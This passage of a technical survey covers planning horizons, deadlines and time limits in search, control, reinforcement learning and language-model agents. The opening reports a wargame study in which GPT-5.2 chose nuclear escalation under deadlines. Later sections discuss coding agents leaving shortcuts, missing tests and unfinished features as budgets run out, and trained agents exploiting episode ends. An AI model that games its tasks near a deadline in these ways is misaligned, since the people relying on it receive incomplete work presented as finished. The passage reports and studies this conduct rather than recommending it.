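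Payne suggests that training on human judgements gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that time pressure can overcome, though he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Without a deadline, the model kept holding back while it lost ground, which looks a little like endless deferral. But in its written reasoning it described avoiding nuclear war as a goal in itself, so it may not have been putting anything off.

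The sample is small. If deadlines had no effect and GPT-5.2's six wins fell at random among its twelve games, it would lose all four games without a deadline about 3% of the time. The mix of opponents also differed between games with and without deadlines, although against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline. A more serious problem, which Payne points out, is that the deadlines were part of the scenarios. A player might take greater risks to save a regime than to protect an alliance's credibility, even if neither game had a deadline.

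The experiment permitted nuclear strikes, so no model broke a rule by choosing one. GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended tests apparently did not carry over to the task with a deadline. Testing whether a deadline also makes a model break an explicit prohibition would require including one in the instructions and running the same task with and without the time limit.

### What a clean test would vary

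An experimenter first has to make sure that the model knows when the end will come. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared how models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with how a rational player would act if the last round were known. The models cooperated in 89 to 95% of cases through round 15, which looked like a large departure from theory. A correction in the second version explains that the prompts had never told the models when the game would end. Steady cooperation can be rational when the ending is unknown, so the result doesn't show how the models treat a known last round. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses a better contrast, between games with a fixed, known number of rounds and games that continue after each round with a stated probability.

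A useful test for a working agent separates the real limit from the announced one. Suppose that every run of a coding task stops at 200,000 tokens, but some agents are told nothing about a limit, some are told it is 200,000 and some are told it is one million. The experimenter also varies whether another agent will continue the work and whether the first agent's score includes the second agent's success. Shortcuts, missing tests and unfinished features are then compared at 150,000 tokens, where the amount of earlier text is nearly equal across all groups but the explanations predict different results.

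| Explanation | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Lost information | Fuller notes or an uncut history, whatever limit the prompt announces |
| Inability | Easier remaining work, at any point in the run |
| Training with length limits | The number of tokens used so far, even when the prompt announces no limit |
| Imitation of human deadlines | The wording, such as "by Friday evening" instead of a token count |
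| Terminal-state neglect | A score or instruction that gives value to what comes afterwards |

The explanations can overlap, since a habit from training may itself be a form of terminal-state neglect. Announcing a false limit also deceives the model, and a capable model might notice, for example because the tokens it has used don't match the supposed budget. An experimenter could avoid this by actually giving some agents the larger budget and comparing all of them at 150,000 tokens, before any reaches its limit.

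Such a test needs many more runs than published comparisons of deadlines have used. To detect a drop in the share of features completed from 80% to 70% with the usual error rates (a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real effect), an experimenter needs about 290 independent runs in each group.

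## Does planning further ahead, or replanning more often, always help?

Planning further ahead can make an agent's decisions worse, even when the agent seems to need a longer window because it leaves half-finished code for its successor. Replanning more often can also make decisions worse, even when an agent seems to need it because it keeps following a bad plan. The chain of masses became unstable when its controller looked four steps ahead instead of three, even though the controller had an exact model and an exact search. Most planners have neither, so a longer window can also harm their decisions through errors in their estimates.

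### When deeper search picks worse moves

In some games, searching deeper makes a program's choice of move steadily worse. Beal, Nau and Pearl discovered this effect, known as lookahead pathology. Until about 1980, nearly everyone in the field had believed that deeper search would improve the choice. The programs use a procedure called minimax, which scores the positions where the search stops and then works backwards, taking the highest score where the program is to move and the lowest where its opponent is. Minimax treats these scores as if they were exact.

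A two-level calculation shows how this happens. In the game, every position has two moves and is either won or lost for the program under perfect play, and the true values of neighbouring positions are independent. Of the positions where the search stops, 38.2% are won, the proportion that keeps the game balanced however many moves remain. The program judges each of these positions correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors.

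One level up, the program is to move. If the position there is lost, both moves lead to lost positions, and the program misjudges it as won if it overrates at least one of them, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%. It misjudges a won position as lost in 7.1% of cases. Two levels up, the opponent is to move, and the position is won only if both moves lead to won positions. The program recognises both with probability 0.929², or 86.3%, so it misjudges 13.7% of won positions. By a similar calculation, it misjudges 14.3% of lost ones, so both error rates are higher than the 10% it had before looking ahead.

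| Levels searched below each move | Won position looks lost | Lost position looks won | Correct choice between a winning and a losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 81.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 27.5% | 75.2% |

This result depends on neighbouring positions being independent. If the four positions two levels down always had the same true value, the error rates would fall to 2.0% and 3.6%, and the program would choose correctly 97.2% of the time. It would then have four noisy estimates of the same value, which are more reliable together than one. When the values are unrelated, the extra estimates only add chances for error.

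*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) compares two games that differ only in whether closely related positions tend to have similar values. In the first game, devised by Pearl, the board is a grid of random ones and zeros. The players alternate, one keeping the left or right half of the remaining board and the other keeping the top or bottom half, until a single square is left. The player who moves last wins if that square is a one. The program scores a position by counting its ones. The second game has the same rules, but the value of each square comes from summing small random steps along the branches of the game tree, which tends to give closely related positions similar values. The table gives the chance that the program chooses correctly with 14 moves left, when one move wins and the other loses.

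| Search depth | Pearl's game | Game with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 59.2% | 89.8% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a 12-move search is hardly better than tossing a coin, although searching one move further would settle the result. The count of ones also becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game, so deeper searches use better scores and still choose worse. Nau therefore rejected the suggestion that chess escapes the effect because its positions become easier to judge near the end. Chess programs of the time were also notoriously bad at judging endgames. He thought chess more likely escapes the effect because a position changes only a little with each move, so a strong position mostly leads to other strong ones.

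Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found that looking ahead was sometimes harmful in real games: two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a single player slides numbered tiles into order. The effect was strongest when positions offered many moves, neighbouring positions had little in common, and the scoring rule could give only a few different values.

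Deeper search can also choose worse actions in the 8-puzzle, which has no opponent, so minimax cannot be the only cause. Bulitko and colleagues (2003), in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search*, showed that this can happen even when the distance estimate never exceeds the true distance and never changes by more than the length of a step. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) describes the effect as a practical problem for programs that find routes across a map.

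Monte Carlo tree search, the method used by FLARE and the simulated procrastinator, can also suffer from lookahead pathology. It averages the results of many simulated continuations, whereas minimax takes the highest or lowest score. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) built games with an adjustable "critical rate", the chance that a move other than the designated right one turns a winning position into a losing one. They proved that when the rate is 1 and the search explores evenly enough, more simulations can lead to worse choices, even if the search is given the true value of every position it visits.

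The averaging causes this. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the difference between the share of won positions below the winning move and the share below the losing move halves with each further level. Ten levels down, it is less than 0.1 percentage points. A search that spreads out evenly spends most of its visits at the deepest levels it has reached, so the informative results near the top have less weight in the average as the search deepens.

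The proof needs an extreme amount of exploration, but the effect appeared with much less in experiments with up to 100,000 simulations per move. It appeared at every exploration setting when the critical rate was 1 and was almost absent when the rate was 0.5. Between 40% and 50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled had critical rates above 0.9. However, the rate in chess varies between positions, and they leave open whether the effect matters in real applications.

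### Long plans from an uncertain model

A chess program plans with the exact rules of its game. A planner that has learned its model from limited experience may do better with a shorter window, even with unlimited computing time. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the task's discount factor from the one the planner uses. A discount factor γ gives an effective horizon H of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a planner that uses 0.9 in a task whose own discount factor is 0.99 looks about 10 steps ahead instead of about 100.

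Suppose the planner knows the rewards and has observed each action n times in each state. With high probability, it loses at most the following, compared with the best possible policy:

> R (H* − H) + 2 R H² √( L / 2n ).

R is the largest reward for a single step, and H* is the task's horizon. L is a logarithm that grows with the number of states and actions, the confidence required, and the number of policies that could be optimal for a planner with horizon H. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which falls to zero as H approaches H*. The second is the loss from model errors, which grows with the square of H because a longer plan uses the model more often and has more reward at stake each time. If L stayed constant, four times as much data would justify a horizon twice as long.

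Jiang and colleagues compare the second term with overfitting in statistics, where a flexible formula fits the random noise in a small sample. A planner with a discount of zero always takes the highest immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal for it, whatever its model of the environment. As the discount approaches 1, the number of policies that could be optimal rises. In a task with ten states and two actions, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, one is more likely to look best only because of gaps in the data.

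They tested this on 1,000 random tasks of that size, with a true discount of 0.99. The planner learned its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 random runs of ten steps each and then computed the best policy for that model. Its loss was lowest at an intermediate discount, which averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 (a horizon of only two or three steps) and rose with the amount of data.

The formula predicts the direction of these results, but its bound is far too conservative to use for choosing the horizon. Fifty runs provide about 25 observations of each action in each state, and with so few, a planner that followed the bound would not look ahead at all. Cross-validation worked much better. The planner computed policies from part of its data, tested them on a model built from the rest, and chose a discount close to the best one at every sample size.

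A planner with an exact model can have the same problem if it can only sample a few possible futures. In a simulated task where a robot collects rocks, Jiang and colleagues gave a tree search 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision. An intermediate search depth was best each time, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) confirmed the pattern in random tasks of the same kind. The best horizon can also vary within a task, since a model may be accurate in familiar states and poor elsewhere. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and sets its planning horizon to match, which made training more efficient. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) reports that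 a short horizon may be especially useful when the agent cannot observe the whole state. Most language-model agents have this limitation. For example, a web agent cannot read a page before opening it.

### When more foresight changes nothing

Looking further ahead can also make no difference. Operations researchers call a planning window a forecast horizon if it is long enough that extending it would not change the next decision.

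An energy store shows why such a point can exist. Suppose the best plan fills the store completely on Tuesday and empties it on Wednesday. News about Friday might be a reason to carry more or less energy forward, but the store cannot be more than full on Tuesday or less than empty on Wednesday, so today's decision stays the same. Reaching both limits is sufficient but not necessary for a forecast horizon, and the two-plan test by Prat and colleagues also finds the horizons that this condition misses.

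They also calculated how much profit the two usual shortcuts lose over three months of Danish prices, compared with a window that is always long enough. The shortcuts are a 48-hour window and a 24-hour window that must end with as much energy as it began with. The table shows the losses.

| Store | 48-hour window | 24-hour window, fixed final level |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (fills in 12 hours) | 0.3% | 17% |
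| Fast, with low efficiency | 22% | 49% |
| Slow (fills in 56 hours) | 14% | 37% |
| Slow, with leakage | 136% | 362% |

A loss of more than 100% means the store lost money. With the 48-hour window, the leaking store also charged and discharged about a third more energy than it should have, which would wear it out sooner. But the extra foresight was worth almost nothing for the efficient fast store.

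A window that fails the test may still be good enough. For the leaking store, a 96-hour window was too short to settle the first day's decision. The loss could have reached €51.40 in the worst case, where the most extreme price permitted on the market arrived just when the store could not respond. With the prices that actually followed, the loss was €0.003.

Ofoe, Wang and Wu (2025), in *On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling*, use a more direct test. They use hindsight to calculate the best schedule for a whole period, then look for the shortest moving window that reproduces every action in that schedule. For a 10 MWh store over 2,184 hours of Danish prices, that window was 60 hours. A four-hour window lost more than 40% of the profit. When they made the store more efficient and removed its leakage, no window of up to 88 hours reproduced every action.

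The 60-hour figure applies only to that store and those prices, whereas a window that passes Prat and colleagues' test is long enough whatever prices come later. A window that fails to match every action may still lose little money, since an efficient store can have many different schedules that earn almost the same. Both studies assume perfect price forecasts within the window. Real forecasts get less accurate further ahead, so the last hours of a long window may add more error than information, as in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

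### Schedules that keep changing

Frequent replanning lets a planner correct for disturbances and wrong forecasts, but a small change in a forecast can change the whole schedule. Suppose a factory pays €100 for each production run and €1 a week for each unit it stores. Customers want 50 units in week 1, 70 in week 2 and 60 in week 3, and the forecast for week 4 rises from 88 units to 92. With the first forecast, the cheapest plan is to produce in weeks 1 and 3. With the second, it is to produce in weeks 1, 2 and 4, which cuts the first run from 120 units to 50.

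| Production runs | Cost if week 4 needs 88 | Cost if week 4 needs 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 3 | €358 | €362 |
| Weeks 1, 2 and 4 | €360 | €360 |

When the forecast for three weeks away rises by four units, the best plan cuts this week's output from 120 units to 50 and moves or adds every run but the first. This saves €2. If the forecast drops back to 88 tomorrow, the best plan changes back. Production planners call this nervousness. The calculation leaves out the cost of changing the plan after a supplier has shipped materials or workers have arranged their shifts, for example. A new week entering the planning window can have the same effect, even if no forecast has changed.

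Planners often respond by freezing the first part of the schedule. If the factory freezes weeks 1 and 2, it makes 120 units now and nothing next week, whatever the new forecast is, but it can still change weeks 3 and 4. If the forecast for week 4 is then 92, the factory pays €2 more than it would if it could change every week. If the forecast rises to 150, it can add a run in week 4 and pay €370, compared with €360 if it could change every week and €420 if it had frozen all four. In this example, the two-week freeze never adds more than €10 to the cost, however wrong the forecast for week 4 is. It could add much more if the demand for week 2 changed.

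Another response is to add a penalty to any plan that departs from the previous one. With a penalty of €10, the factory would keep its schedule if the forecast for week 4 were below 100 units and rewrite it if the forecast were above 100. The penalty prevents reversals for trivial reasons and still allows large corrections, but somebody has to estimate what a change really costs.

### How often should a language-model agent plan?

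A language model's plans can change even when no forecast does, because the model may write a different plan each time it receives the same information. Suppose an agent stands midway between two exits, five steps from each, and picks one at random whenever it plans. It gets out in 5 steps if it plans once, but needs 25 on average if it replans at every step, because it wanders back and forth. The two plans are equally good, so the extra 20 steps come entirely from switching between them.

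Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, looked for this effect in two environments. In the first, an agent that can see only the nearby part of a network must find its way to a target. The second is Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and tries to stay alive. They told Llama 3.3 70B to write a plan before every action, at fixed intervals, or never. The table gives the model's Crafter results over 100 games per setting, with no training on the game.

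| Planning | Share of maximum reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 34.3% | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 37.9% | 11,511 |
| Every step | 34.9% | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning at every fourth step and gained almost nothing over not planning at all. In the network, the agent that planned at every step returned most often to the place it had just left, as the example with two exits suggests. Agents that never planned also backtracked often, and planning occasionally reduced this.

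Switching may not be the only cause of the decline, because frequent plans also fill the context with text that can distract a model from more important information. In Crafter, some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's decline came from confusing the plan format with the markers for its own reasoning. The best interval also differed between models. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini did best on the network task with no plan or one at the start, perhaps because the task was too easy for it to need more.

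These results seem to conflict with FLARE's, where replanning after every action did slightly better than carrying out a whole plan, though the difference was within the margin of error. But FLARE simulates and compares several paths before it acts, while the agents in Crafter only write down a new intention. Comparing options should make a planner less likely to change course at random.

Paglieri and colleagues report that telling models to plan only when necessary was unreliable, because they tended to plan either always or never. They therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, with the interval varying from game to game. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in Crafter, letting it decide at each step whether to write a new plan.

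| Training of the 8B model | Never plans | Decides when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 27.4% | 21.0% |
| Both | 29.8% | 38.7% |

Without the examples, the agent that was free to plan wrote about 10,800 tokens per game and scored lower than one that never planned. With both stages, the agent wrote about 1,700 tokens and slightly outscored the 70B model at its best planning interval, although the larger model had no training on the game. When the experimenters added a penalty for every token of planning, the agent planned less and its score hardly changed. They suggest that by then much of the planning had become part of how it ordinarily chose actions.

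The trained agent still abandoned most of its plans. According to another language model that judged the games, it completed 20% of them within 15 steps and replaced a further 41% for a good reason, such as a new threat. After imitation alone, the figures were 16% and 35%.

### Commitment and correction

Paglieri and colleagues propose that an agent should replan when the expected gain from a new plan exceeds its cost in tokens, delay and instability. A simple version of this rule explains why an intermediate interval can be best. Let each new plan cost c, and let a plan lose d in value with every step after the agent made it, because the situation has moved on. An agent that plans every k steps then pays on average

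> c/k + d(k − 1)/2 per step.

With c = 8 and d = 1, the loss is 8 when planning at every step, 4.5 at every second step, 3.5 at every fourth and 4.5 at every eighth. If the situation changes four times as fast, the best interval falls from four steps to two. It makes sense to keep a plan for longer when the plan is better or the environment is more stable. General plans can also be kept for longer, because "find iron" stays useful longer than a list of exact moves, though it gives less guidance at each step.

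Coding agents often keep a stable goal but stay flexible about the steps. The feature list that Anthropic's engineers gave Claude stayed in place across sessions, while each session could decide how to make progress on it. A factory with a partly frozen schedule also fixes part of its plan, but it fixes the next few steps rather than the distant goal.

Replanning at a fixed interval is still a crude rule, because a plan can lose its value in a single step. The trained agent in Crafter stopped what it was doing to look for food when its health was low. In another game, it kept to a sound plan for making a tool and failed because it had not checked that the furnace it needed was within reach.

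## Which failures appear in long-horizon reinforcement learning?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can be short-sighted even if it never plans, because four training settings limit how far in the future a reward can be and still influence an action.

| Setting | How it limits the horizon | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | It sets an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps | Late rewards count for too little |
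| Time limit of an episode | The record of rewards stops after T steps | Losses after step T never reach the agent |
| Length of imagined rollouts | A learned model supplies H steps, and a learned value stands for the rest | The value of the last imagined state is wrong |
| Steps before bootstrapping | The learner adds up n recorded rewards, then an estimate of the rest | Each estimate inherits the errors of later ones |

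The discount factor is often part of the goal. The other three mostly make training faster or more stable, so the agent's owner may not want the behaviour they produce.

### Cut-offs that are not real endings

Trainers usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps and restart the agent somewhere else, so that it meets a variety of situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a common mistake in which the learning program treats this cut-off like a real ending, such as a fall, after which no more reward can come. This mistake builds terminal-state neglect into the training data.

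Suppose a simulated robot earns 1 point for every step it stays on its feet, and γ is 0.99. If it never falls, its true value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the estimated value of a state towards a target, which consists of the reward r just received and the estimated value of the next state s′:

> target = r + γV(s′), or only r if the episode really ended.

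Now the trainer stops the episode while the robot is walking steadily. If the program treats this as a real ending, the target is 1. If it bootstraps, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The same stride also occurs in the middle of episodes, where the target includes the future. A robot that cannot see the clock therefore gets contradictory targets for what looks like one state, and it learns an average. If all steps look alike and one in T is the last, the average satisfies

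> V = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)V.

This gives a value of 91 for T = 1,000, 75 for T = 300 and 34 for T = 50. A 50-step limit has the same effect as lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.97. If the robot could earn 50 points by diving forward and falling, it should keep walking instead, which is worth 100. A robot trained with a 50-step limit would dive at any time, because it cannot observe how many steps remain.

Pardo and colleagues propose two fixes, depending on whether the deadline is real. If it is real, the cut-off target is correct, and the agent needs the time left as part of its input. They show why with a two-state task in which the agent can stay in a safe place for no reward, or jump once for 1 point into a trap where it loses 1 point at every later step. An agent that sees the time left learns to wait and jump at the last step, which is end-of-horizon exploitation but the right behavior in this task.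 Without that input, an agent can do no better than stay in the safe place.

A clock can also help an agent decide how much risk to take. In another of their tasks, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars can wait, which moves the car forward 50% of the time, or overtake, which succeeds 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. Suppose the exit is one place ahead and the car otherwise stays where it is. With one step left, the driver should overtake (80% against 50%). With two steps left, the driver should wait first and then overtake if necessary, which succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking at once and trying again if necessary. The agent with a clock learned to adjust its risk to the time and distance left, while agents without one settled on various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

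If the deadline exists only in training, bootstrapping at the cut-off fixes the problem. One example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When its input included the time left and episodes lasted 300 steps, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained distance but would have led to a fall if the simulation had continued. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". With bootstrapping at the cut-off and similarly short episodes, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

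They found the same result in a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, about enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent that bootstrapped reached far more targets than the standard one.

Ignoring the distinction can also make learning unstable. On standard robot tasks without discounting, agents that lacked a clock often diverged drastically during training. Many methods learn from a store of old transitions, which become misleading as the agent's behavior changes, because that behavior affects how often a cut-off occurs in a given state. In a grid task with a 200-step limit, the standard agent got worse quickly as the store grew, while bootstrapping removed almost all of this effect.

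Bootstrapping cannot reveal a loss the agent has never encountered. If a machine always breaks down at step 400 and every training episode covers steps 1 to 300, the estimate at step 300 is not based on any data from later steps. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states, which would let some begin late enough to include the breakdown.

### A short plan with a learned value at its end

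Some agents combine reinforcement learning with a receding-horizon planner. In Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, the agent learns a model of its environment and a value function Q, and then plans H steps ahead by maximising

> R(0) + γR(1) + … + γ^(H−1) R(H−1) + γ^H Q(z(H), a(H)).

R is the predicted reward, and z is a compressed description of the state containing only what the agent needs to predict rewards and values. The planner draws many random action sequences, scores them with this formula, shifts its sampling towards the highest-scoring ones and repeats. It carries out the first action and plans again, as in model predictive control, with Q as a learned terminal value. With the same settings for every task, the method outperformed earlier ones across 104 simulated control tasks.

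A later version uses a window of only three steps by default. With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward of 1, those steps contribute 2.97 to the score and the terminal value contributes 97.03. The planner therefore depends heavily on how well Q ranks the states reachable in three steps.

Agents of the Dreamer family also use a learned model, a short window and a learned terminal value, but they use them during training rather than when acting. From each state the agent has visited, the model predicts a short continuation, and the learned value scores its last state. Training improves the policy on these predicted sequences. When the agent acts, it applies the policy without an explicit planning window, but any error in the terminal value has already shaped that policy.

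### Why overrated states stay overrated

A planner that compares many plans tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose 100 plans end in states that are all worth 100, and the learned value of each state has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10. The plan that looks best will have an estimated final value of about 125 on average. If one plan were really better by 5, the planner would often still choose another.

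In ordinary reinforcement learning, overestimated values partly correct themselves because the agent goes to the overrated state, receives less reward than expected, and lowers its estimate. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's learned values with the average returns of 100 episodes and found that this correction fails.

| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate |
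|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

In the harder tasks, the estimates showed no tendency to approach the true values.

This happens because the learned value is for a different policy from the one that collects the data. The planner chooses the actions that the agent carries out, so it determines what data are collected. The learned value, however, estimates the return if a separate policy network chose the actions. This network proposes actions to the planner and also supplies the action at the end of each plan. If the network would choose an action that the planner never takes, the data contain no examples that could correct an inflated value. When the agent reaches a state where an earlier plan ended, it plans again and acts differently from the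 network, so the old estimate remains untested.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a world of six states, two of them final. Starting from the left, looking one step ahead lets a planner always choose the better final state, worth 10. It therefore never visits the other final state and doesn't learn that it has overestimated that state's value. Starting from the right, it relies on that estimate and goes to the wrong state. A greedy agent without lookahead would have entered the overrated state earlier and corrected the error.

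A longer window reduces the dependence on Q. If the model and the search are exact and Q differs from the best possible value by at most e in any state, the planner loses at most

> 2γ^H e / (1 − γ^H).

For γ = 0.99, the limit is 198e with a one-step window, 65e with three steps and 19e with ten. These are worst cases, and they leave out the model errors that a longer window adds. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) explains that the original version of the method, *TD-MPC*, allowed for these errors by lengthening the window gradually from one step while the model was still inaccurate.

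Lin and colleagues keep the planner unchanged and add a term to the policy network's training that rewards it for choosing actions the planner would have chosen. The learned value estimates are then for actions that appear in the data. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and markedly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks in the table. Average performance more than doubled on 14 humanoid tasks but improved only slightly on seven mostly simpler tasks. A version in which the network only imitated the planner did almost as well, which suggests that staying close to the data mattered more than seeking high values.

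There are other obstacles besides inflated values. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, build on this remedy in a method called PL-MPC. Among other changes, they train several value functions and lower a state's terminal value when their estimates differ. For example, suppose one plan ends in a state with an estimated value of 120 and a difference between estimates of 30, and another ends in a state with a value of 110 and a difference of 5. If the planner subtracts half the difference, the scores are 105 and 107.5, so it chooses the second plan. The table shows average returns on some of their tasks.

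| Humanoid task | TD-MPC2 | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 196 | 852 | 658 |
| Slide | 210 | 902 | 910 |
| Hurdles | 86 | 199 | 466 |
| Balance, hard version | 102 | 98 | 387 |
| Sit, hard version | 744 | 821 | 635 |

TD-M(PC)² made no difference on the hard balancing task, and PL-MPC did worse than TD-M(PC)² at running and sitting. PL-MPC's results also varied greatly between training runs, with a mean of 387 and a standard deviation of 255 for balancing. PL-MPC changes three parts of the method at once, and removing these changes one at a time had different effects on different tasks, so more cautious terminal values cannot explain all of the improvement.

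A wrong value estimate could also make an agent wait forever. Suppose an agent can collect 10 points now, but its learned value for waiting is 12. It waits and receives nothing, and the next target for the value of waiting is γ × 12, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the estimate falls below 10 after 19 such updates, and the agent collects. With γ = 1, the target stays at 12, so the estimate never falls and the agent never collects. Discounting therefore gives some protection against endless deferral, but only while the agent keeps learning, because an estimate fixed above 10 would keep it waiting whatever the value of γ.

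### Errors that add up over long tasks

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) asked whether more data would be enough to solve long tasks. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying actions itself. For each of four simulated robot tasks, they recorded up to one billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks were arranging eight cubes, solving a 20-button puzzle, solving a 24-button puzzle, and guiding a humanoid through a giant maze.

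Four standard methods failed to solve the full set of tasks even with all the data, and none ever arranged the cubes. Their performance often levelled off well below 100%. Park and colleagues also tried networks up to 35 times larger, smaller learning rates, longer training and several other changes. Some helped on individual tasks, but none worked in general. The same methods generally did well with only two cubes or 16 buttons, so the type of recording did not cause the failures.

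One suspected cause of failure in long-horizon reinforcement learning is the long chain of value estimates. In one-step temporal-difference (TD) learning, the estimated value of each state depends on the estimate for the next state, and so on. To test whether this chain causes failures, researchers built a "combination lock", a row of up to 4,096 states with two actions each. The right action moves the agent forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal. The training data covered all states and actions evenly, so the results did not depend on how well the agent explored.

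Suppose each update adds an error of 0.1. Over 4,096 steps, the errors total about 410. If the learner instead sums 64 recorded rewards before it uses an estimate, only 64 updates separate the first state from the goal, and the errors total 6.4. In the first state, the right action is only 1 point better than the wrong one, so small differences in error can reverse the choice.

The experiment followed this pattern. The one-step learner's success fell faster as the lock grew longer. Its value estimates were also much less accurate, especially in states far from the goal. But both learners fitted their own training targets about equally well, so someone monitoring only the training error would have seen little wrong with the one-step learner.

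For the robot tasks, Park and colleagues used a discount of 0.999 and added up 25 or 50 rewards before bootstrapping. With this discount, an error of b in every one-step update can accumulate to 1,000b. With 50-step updates, the total is at most about 20b.

Their method, SHARSA, also shortens the chain of decisions. It proposes 32 intermediate goals, each 25 or 50 steps away, and chooses the one with the highest learned value. A second policy, trained by imitation, picks the next action towards that goal. The agent chooses a goal again at every step, so it is itself a receding-horizon planner with a learned terminal value. The table shows success rates with a billion transitions.

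| Task | One-step updates | Multi-step updates | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 16% | 71% | 96% |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 16% | 36% | 71% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 21% |

The first two columns use the same method and differ mainly in the number of rewards before bootstrapping. Different tasks seem to need different changes. In the maze, with 100 million transitions, multi-step updates raised success from 36% to 91%, while SHARSA reached 53%. On the cubes, a two-level policy that imitated the recordings without learning any values did slightly better than SHARSA (27%). SHARSA had reached 36% there with a tenth of the data, so more data did not always help.

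### Is the horizon too short or too long?

These results seem to contradict the view that short horizons cause the trouble, but the contradiction is partly a matter of terminology. A multi-step target consists of n rewards followed by an estimated value, just like a planner's objective. What Park and colleagues call horizon reduction increases n from 1 to 25 or 50. This leaves fewer estimates between an action and the distant goal, but the goal stays just as far away and the discount still gives it weight. Control theorists likewise recommend that a planner with a poor terminal value look further ahead before relying on it.

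A planner with an exact model can search for the best actions over a longer window, whereas a multi-step learner has to use the recorded actions. If a recorded robot pressed the right button and then wandered about for 20 steps, the wandering lowers the value that a 25-step target gives to pressing the button. A one-step target avoids this because it is calculated as if the robot acts well from the next step on. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their methods need recordings that are nearly optimal over short stretches. Their recordings came from scripted robots, and they had removed other difficulties, such as learning from camera images, so the best window length could be much shorter with messier data.

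Model errors are one reason to keep imagined rollouts short, but probably not the only one. Boyalakuntla and colleagues cite experiments in which longer rollouts brought diminishing gains even with an exact model.

### Answers cut off by a length limit

A version of the time-limit problem appears when language models are trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer of up to a fixed number of tokens, and a program checks the result. If the model reaches the limit before giving a result, many training programs score the answer as wrong, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound.

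Suppose careful reasoning solves a problem 80% of the time but takes 10,000 tokens, while a quick attempt takes 3,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, careful reasoning scores 0 and quick attempts average 0.3, so training favours quick attempts. With a limit of 16,000, training favours careful reasoning. A model trained with the lower limit may keep making quick attempts even when it is later allowed more tokens.

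In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40% of answers hit an 8,000-token limit at the start of training. For roughly the first hundred steps, accuracy rose mainly because fewer answers were cut off. The finished answers became more accurate only later. *PAEC* (2026) reports that about a tenth of answers were too long at first, and that this share fell as the model adapted to the limit.

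Many of these training methods can't use bootstrapping, the obvious fix, because they compare several answers to the same question and don't learn a value function. Trainers have tried other solutions.

| Treatment of cut-off answers | What the model learns from them |
|---|---|
| Score them as wrong | Finish in time, even at the expense of sound reasoning |
| Mask them, so they do not affect training | Nothing, including any reason to finish |
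| Penalise length gradually near the limit | Finish in time, with a smaller penalty for a near miss |

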